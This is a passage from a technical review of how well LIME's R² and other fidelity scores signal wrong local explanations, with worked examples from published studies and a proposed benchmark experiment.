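Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, work out when a small average error does mean that the explanation can be trusted at the explained input. They code every feature as −1 or 1, and they require the surrogate g to use at most k features and to match the black box f exactly at the input x. The fidelity error is the average of (g(z) − f(z))²/4 over the neighbourhood. The relevance error is the average of (f(z) − f(x))²/4 over only those samples z where g(z) = g(x). In a yes-or-no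 loan decision explained by income and debt ratio, a relevance error of 0.02 can mean that 2% of the applicants who match the explained applicant on both features get a different decision.

Their bound follows in a few steps. On the samples in question, g(z) = g(x) = f(x), so the two errors are equal sample by sample. These samples include all those that agree with x on the k features. In the neighbourhoods that Koriche and colleagues use, each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), where a larger σ means a tighter neighbourhood, so the samples that agree on all k features make up a share 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. An average over part of the samples can exceed the overall average by at most the inverse of that part's share, which gives

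relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error

With five features, the factor is 32 when σ = 0, which spreads the samples evenly over all inputs, and 1.9 when σ = 2.

This result doesn't cover LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's surrogate generally doesn't equal the black box at the explained input, so the first step fails. Koriche and colleagues found that LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their own two methods, because it doesn't have to match the black box at x, but its relevance error was consistently higher. That is not surprising, since they designed their methods with relevance in mind, but it shows that the surrogate with the better fit can be the less reliable explanation.

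### Fit and correctness in generated models

In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) proposed a way to measure whether explainers that predict a model's output well also explain it correctly. They published a revised version in 2023 as *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*. The black boxes are sums of terms that each use one or more features, and the ground truth is each term's contribution to the output.

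An explainer that gives one number per feature has no number for an interaction term. Carmichael and Scheirer handle this with the MatchEffects algorithm, which links each term of the model to every explained feature that appears in it, then compares the true and explained totals for each linked group. For 3x₁ + x₂x₃ at (1, 2, 2), the true contributions are 3 and 4. The algorithm compares the explainer's contribution for x₁ with 3, and the sum of its contributions for x₂ and x₃ with 4. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the two terms share x₂, so all three features fall into one group and the algorithm compares only the overall totals.

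An explainer could score perfectly if everything fell into one group, so they also report how good the matching is. For each link, they divide the number of shared features by the number that appear on either side, then average within groups and across groups. In 3x₁ + x₂x₃, the group for x₁ scores 1 and the group for the product scores ½, so the average is 0.75. The comparison is still lenient, because an explanation that credited x₂ with the full 4 and x₃ with nothing would pass.

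They also score the direction of the list of contributions by cosine distance, which is 0 for a perfect match. Like R², this measure can look good when the surrogate misses a smaller term entirely. For 10x₁ + x₂x₃ at (1, 2, 2), the true contributions are 10 from x₁ and 4 from x₂x₃, and a surrogate that reports 10 and 0 has a cosine distance of only 0.07.

The main test used 2,000 randomly generated formulas with 2 to 1,024 features, of which up to 95% were unused. The formulas combined operations such as squares, logarithms, products and quotients, with interactions of two or three features. Carmichael and Scheirer ran LIME with 5,000 samples, turned off binning and kept every feature. The other explainers were KernelSHAP, a version of it for dependent features (SHAPR), partial dependence plots, and MAPLE, which fits local linear models using weights from a tree ensemble. For all five, the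 error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the size of each interaction. KernelSHAP had the smallest errors.

LIME returned explanations for only 39% of the models, compared with 91% for KernelSHAP. It typically failed on formulas defined only on a narrow range, such as a logarithm. The data lay between −1 and 1, but with binning off, LIME draws from a normal distribution, which would put about 8% of each feature's values outside that range. The failures also distort the averages. Carmichael and Scheirer explain that LIME seems to improve as features are added because it succeeded only on the simpler of the large models.

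They then used real data to train neural networks with an additive structure and generalised additive models (GAMs), which are sums of smooth curves. For each model, they computed a rank correlation between how accurately the explainers predicted its output and how correct the explanations were.

| Data set | Black box | LIME's cosine distance | Rank correlation | Explainers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
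| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.709 | 0.995 | 5 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.351 | 5 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.781 | 0.800 | 4 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.062 | 1.000 | 4 |
| FICO credit lines | GAM | 0.949 | 0.200 | 4 |
| FICO credit lines | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.800 | 4 |
| MNIST digits | Convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.410 | 5 |

Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that an explainer that predicts accurately does not necessarily explain faithfully. The dominant-term example already proves this, and these correlations add little. With four explainers, a random ordering has a 4 in 24 chance of giving a correlation of 0.8 or more. With five explainers and no ties, a rank correlation must be a multiple of 0.1, so the other three values must come from ties or a different calculation.

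The correlations also compare explainers with each other, using averages over all inputs. A LIME user has one explainer and wants to know which of its explanations to distrust. Even a perfect correlation across explainers would not identify those explanations.

### R² next to known answers

An early example is more encouraging. In *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall (2018) used a known rule to label data that included eight noise features. The label was 1 when x₁x₄ + |x₈|·x₉² was at least 0.42, and Hall then switched about 15% of the labels at random. Hall trained a boosted-tree model on the data and explained three of its predictions with a variant of LIME that sampled real data and binned only the four true features.

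| Predicted value of the explained input | Black box | Surrogate | R² | Noise feature x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.72 | outweighed by the true features |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.57 | fairly large |
| 90th percentile | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.40 | largest of all |

R² fell as the explanations got worse, as a useful warning should. But this result covers only three inputs to one model, and some of the apparent error came from the model. Hall also ran Tree SHAP, which computes Shapley values from the trees themselves. At the median input, Tree SHAP attributed more to x₂ than to x₁, so the model probably did use the noise feature there. At the 90th percentile, it attributed little to x₂, so the error there came from LIME. The gap between the surrogate and the black box at the explained input was widest at the median, so that check makes the median input look most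 suspect, even though the clearer LIME error was at the 90th percentile.

Hall advises always checking the fit and says a poor fit is itself informative, often a sign of extreme nonlinearity or interactions. This is sound, but Hall also calls explanations from poorly fitting surrogates "likely unacceptable", and following that advice would mean discarding the correct explanation of a five-way AND.

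The experiments in *s-LIME* are broader, since they report both average R² and agreement with known features for the same black boxes. For tabular data, agreement is measured by recall, the share of the important features that LIME found. For time series, it is measured by coverage, the share of the important stretches of the series that LIME's chosen stretches overlapped. Fast Shapelets is a decision tree built on shapelets, which are short, characteristic pieces of a series.

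| Data set | Black box | LIME's R² | Recall or coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| StarlightCurves | Logistic regression on shapelets | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| FordA | Logistic regression on shapelets | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Diabetes | Decision tree | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| COMPAS | Decision tree | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| FordA | Fast Shapelets | 0.19 | 0.49 |
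| StarlightCurves | Fast Shapelets | 0.19 | 0.45 |

The two columns have a rank correlation of about 0.83, so a higher R² tends to go with better explanations. The exception, which the threshold formula predicts, is the decision tree on the diabetes data. It has an R² of 0.46, yet LIME found 94% of its important features. The logistic regression on COMPAS has nearly the same R², but LIME found barely half of its important features. A cutoff of 0.5 would flag both models, and a cutoff of 0.4 would pass both.

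*s-LIME* recommends a narrower use of the score, which is to choose the kernel width by R². In its tests on the StarlightCurves data, coverage peaked at the same width as R², both on average and for individual inputs. The choice may have to be made separately for each input, since R² peaked at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02 for three inputs to one deep network. Comparing widths for a single input is easier than comparing inputs, because the black box stays the same. It can still fail, though. For the bell-shaped bump, R² favoured the wide kernel, which gave the feature the wrong sign.

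Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, tested whether R² separates right explanations from wrong ones. Their black box was a network that detects singing in short audio clips. They altered clips slightly to change the network's answer, so they knew what had caused the new answer. LIME divided each clip's spectrogram (a picture of its frequencies over time) into 20 segments and used 8,192 samples.

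To check an explanation, Praher and colleagues took the three segments that LIME ranked highest and applied only the part of the alteration that fell inside them. This reproduced the change of answer for 21% to 53% of clips, depending on the type of attack. Picking the segments with the strongest alteration worked better for nearly every number of segments. The fidelity score, R², was only slightly higher for correct explanations than for wrong ones, and the ranges overlapped strongly.

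Their ground truth is weaker than a planted rule. An alteration spread thinly over many segments may work only when most of them are present, and then no three segments would pass the test. Some explanations they counted as wrong may have been as good as any three-segment answer, which would make the difference in R² less clear.

### Other measures of fidelity

Users can compute several other scores without knowing the right answer. Amparore and colleagues collected four of them in a software package called LEAF. One is local concordance, the agreement between surrogate and black box at the explained input alone. The others are:

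- local fidelity, which they measure by how well the surrogate's class labels match the black box's over LIME's neighbourhood
- reiteration similarity, the average overlap between the sets of features that the explainer selects in repeated runs
- prescriptivity, which tests the explanation as advice for changing the outcome

To measure prescriptivity, they move the input to the nearest point where the surrogate outputs exactly ½ and check how close the black box's output is to ½ there. The score is 1 minus twice the difference, or 0 if that is negative. In one example, the black box predicted a heart risk of 0.81 for a patient. Changing the three features in the explanation, including a drop in systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, lowered the predicted risk to about 0.49, for a score of about 0.98.

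In the first example from Amparore and colleagues, the method with lower local fidelity was more useful by other measures. The black box was a random forest that predicts frequent caffeine use from ten personality traits, and each explanation kept four features. LIME's local fidelity was 0.762 and SHAP's was 0.375. But SHAP had higher prescriptivity, selected the same features on every run and had a local concordance of 0.949, compared with 0.78 for LIME. Amparore and colleagues point out that local fidelity favours LIME, because LIME fits its surrogate to minimise error on the same neighbourhood where local fidelity is measured. They also note that a low score can come from either a bad surrogate or a curved boundary nearby.

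A low local concordance score can warn the user that the surrogate has missed a term. On 10x₁ + x₂x₃ with equal weights, local concordance is 0 at (0, 2, 2), where the black box returns 4 and the surrogate returns 0. It is 1 at (1, 0, 0), where both return 10. The score is low where the missing term is large, which is when the user most needs a warning, but it doesn't identify the missing features.

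Reiteration similarity does less well. With ten features and two selected, x₁ always comes first and the second place goes to one of the other nine at random. The average overlap is low, about 0.41, but a black box that used only x₁ would get the same score.

The LEAF scores don't use a ground truth, so they can't show how often a low score accompanies a wrong explanation. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used a ground truth to test four other metrics. Each metric changes parts of the input and compares the effect on the output with the importance the explanation gives those parts. They trained decision trees on 128-by-128 images of circles, squares and crosses, then scored the trees' own explanations, which should have been perfect. They built each explanation from the pixels the tree tested to reach its answer, weighted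 by the tree's splitting criterion. One image set had plain black backgrounds and the other had photographs of textures.

| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

All four metrics gave false alarms, and three of them got much worse on textures. The researchers think this is mainly because blanking a patch of a textured image produces a picture unlike any in the training data. They conclude that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

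The size of the shortfall is less certain than the table suggests. The weights come from a quantity that the tree computes during training, which may not equal the change in output when a pixel is blanked. A metric based on blanking could then give the explanation a lower score because of a legitimate difference in definition. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues didn't test R², so their results are a reason to test it rather than evidence about it.

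Eshbaugh found a different mismatch after fitting one linear surrogate to a neural network over a whole data set. On medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. The network predicted the real costs with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression on the same data and only 0.67 for the surrogate. The network's advantage over a linear model evidently came from the 8% of its variation that the surrogate missed.

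The same happened with Californian house prices. Eshbaugh trained a network on districts in the middle 80% of incomes and fitted a surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 both there and in the richest tenth of districts. A user could not have learned from R² that the surrogate predicted real prices much worse than the network in the middle range but better than the network in the richest tenth.

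These results are a reason not to read a surrogate's weights as facts about insurance or housing, but they are much weaker evidence about individual LIME explanations. Eshbaugh's surrogates cover the entire data set, so a local one might capture what they missed. The surrogate with an R² of 0.92 also described the network quite well, which is all a local linear surrogate is meant to do. The main lesson for LIME is that the part of a model that matters most for some purpose can account for only a small part of the variation in its output.

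### Mistakes in using R²

LIME computes its R² on the same samples it used to fit the weights, which makes the score too high. Even if the output has nothing to do with any of the d features, an ordinary least-squares fit to n samples has an expected R² of d/(n − 1). With 10 features and 5,000 samples this is 0.002, which is negligible. With 12 features and 25 samples, Captum's default for KernelSHAP, it is 0.5. A narrow kernel also inflates the score, because it leaves few samples with much weight. Shrestha and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring every surrogate on 50,000 newly generated samples. Anyone with access to the black box can do the same on a smaller scale.

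The score also applies only to the neighbourhood on which LIME computed it. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* measured the agreement between LIME and a black box within circles of increasing size around three inputs from the half-moons data. Agreement was significantly worse in the small circles than in the large ones. A user who sees one score for the wide neighbourhood may assume it describes the area right around the input.

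R² becomes uninformative when the black box's output hardly varies, because the formula divides by that variation. Suppose a classifier's output near an input curves gently between 0.9990 and 0.9994. R² could be 0.1, although the surrogate is never off by more than a few ten-thousandths. If the output instead changes linearly between the same values, R² is 1, and a bar chart scaled to the largest weight hides how small the weights are. In both cases, nothing near the input changes the prediction much. Reporting the output's standard deviation next to R² would show this.

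Many users interpret the score without testing what it means. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos write that high fidelity shows that an explanation is a trustworthy account of the model's local behaviour. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), on energy systems, averages R² over all test cases and takes a high value as a sign that LIME's coefficients are good. The average could hide a group of inputs on which LIME fits badly. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, states that low-fidelity explanations fail to reflect the model's behaviour and so are not useful. The five-way AND is a counterexample to this claim about low scores, and 10x₁ + x₂x₃ is a counterexample to the claims about high scores.

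White and d'Avila Garcez raised this objection in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019), which lists among LIME's key problems that it does not measure the fidelity of its regression coefficients. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) makes the same distinction for cases where one language model is used to study another. It scores agreement on outputs separately from agreement on which inputs drive them, because two models can agree on outputs while relying on different inputs.

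When binning is off, R² can't exceed 0.64 for a black box with a single hard threshold, so a cutoff of 0.7 flags every explanation of such a model, including the correct ones. A cutoff that suits a smooth neural network will usually be too strict for a decision tree.

### The experiment that would settle it

To find out how well a low R² warns of an inaccurate explanation, a tester would need to record the R² and the true error for every explained input. No published study appears to have done this for a local linear surrogate across a range of planted rules and plotted the detection rate against the false alarm rate. Praher and colleagues came closest, but they tested only one network and used an indirect ground truth.

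The black boxes should be formulas in code, so that no training error enters. They should include plain sums, curves, thresholds, products, XOR, long ANDs and switches, each with and without a dominant linear term. For each rule, the tester would explain perhaps 1,000 inputs with LIME, once with binning and once without, and compute R² on both the fitting samples and fresh ones. The tester would also have to define a wrong explanation in advance. Here, an explanation is wrong if a feature the rule uses gets no weight or ranks below one it doesn't use. This can be checked against the planted rule alone and avoids arguments about slopes and averages. For twenty rules, the fits would take about 200 million evaluations of simple formulas, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.

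Every possible cutoff then gives two rates, the share of wrong explanations that it flags and the share of correct explanations that it flags by mistake. If the four examples at the start of this section were equally common, the rates would be:

| Cutoff | Wrong explanations flagged | Correct explanations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.995 | 100% | 50% |

Plotting one rate against the other at every cutoff gives a curve, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong explanation has a lower R² than a randomly chosen correct one. An alarm no better than a coin flip has an area of 0.5. In this small example the area is 0.75, which looks fairly good.

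That figure depends almost entirely on the mix of rules. If dominant linear terms were four times as common as XOR among the wrong explanations, and long ANDs nine times as common as smooth curves among the correct ones, the area would fall to 0.28. Explanations with a low R² would then be more likely to be right. The tester should therefore publish a curve for each family of rules as well as a combined one, and explain how they chose the mix.

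The experiment should also compute local concordance, reiteration similarity and the absolute error on the same inputs, since users can obtain them all as easily as R². Local concordance might catch some of the failures that R² misses because one term dominates. The experiment could also measure the gain in R² from adding a column for the product of each pair of features. On 10x₁ + x₂x₃ the total gain is only 0.01, but all of it comes from the x₂x₃ column, so this check would identify the missing pair.
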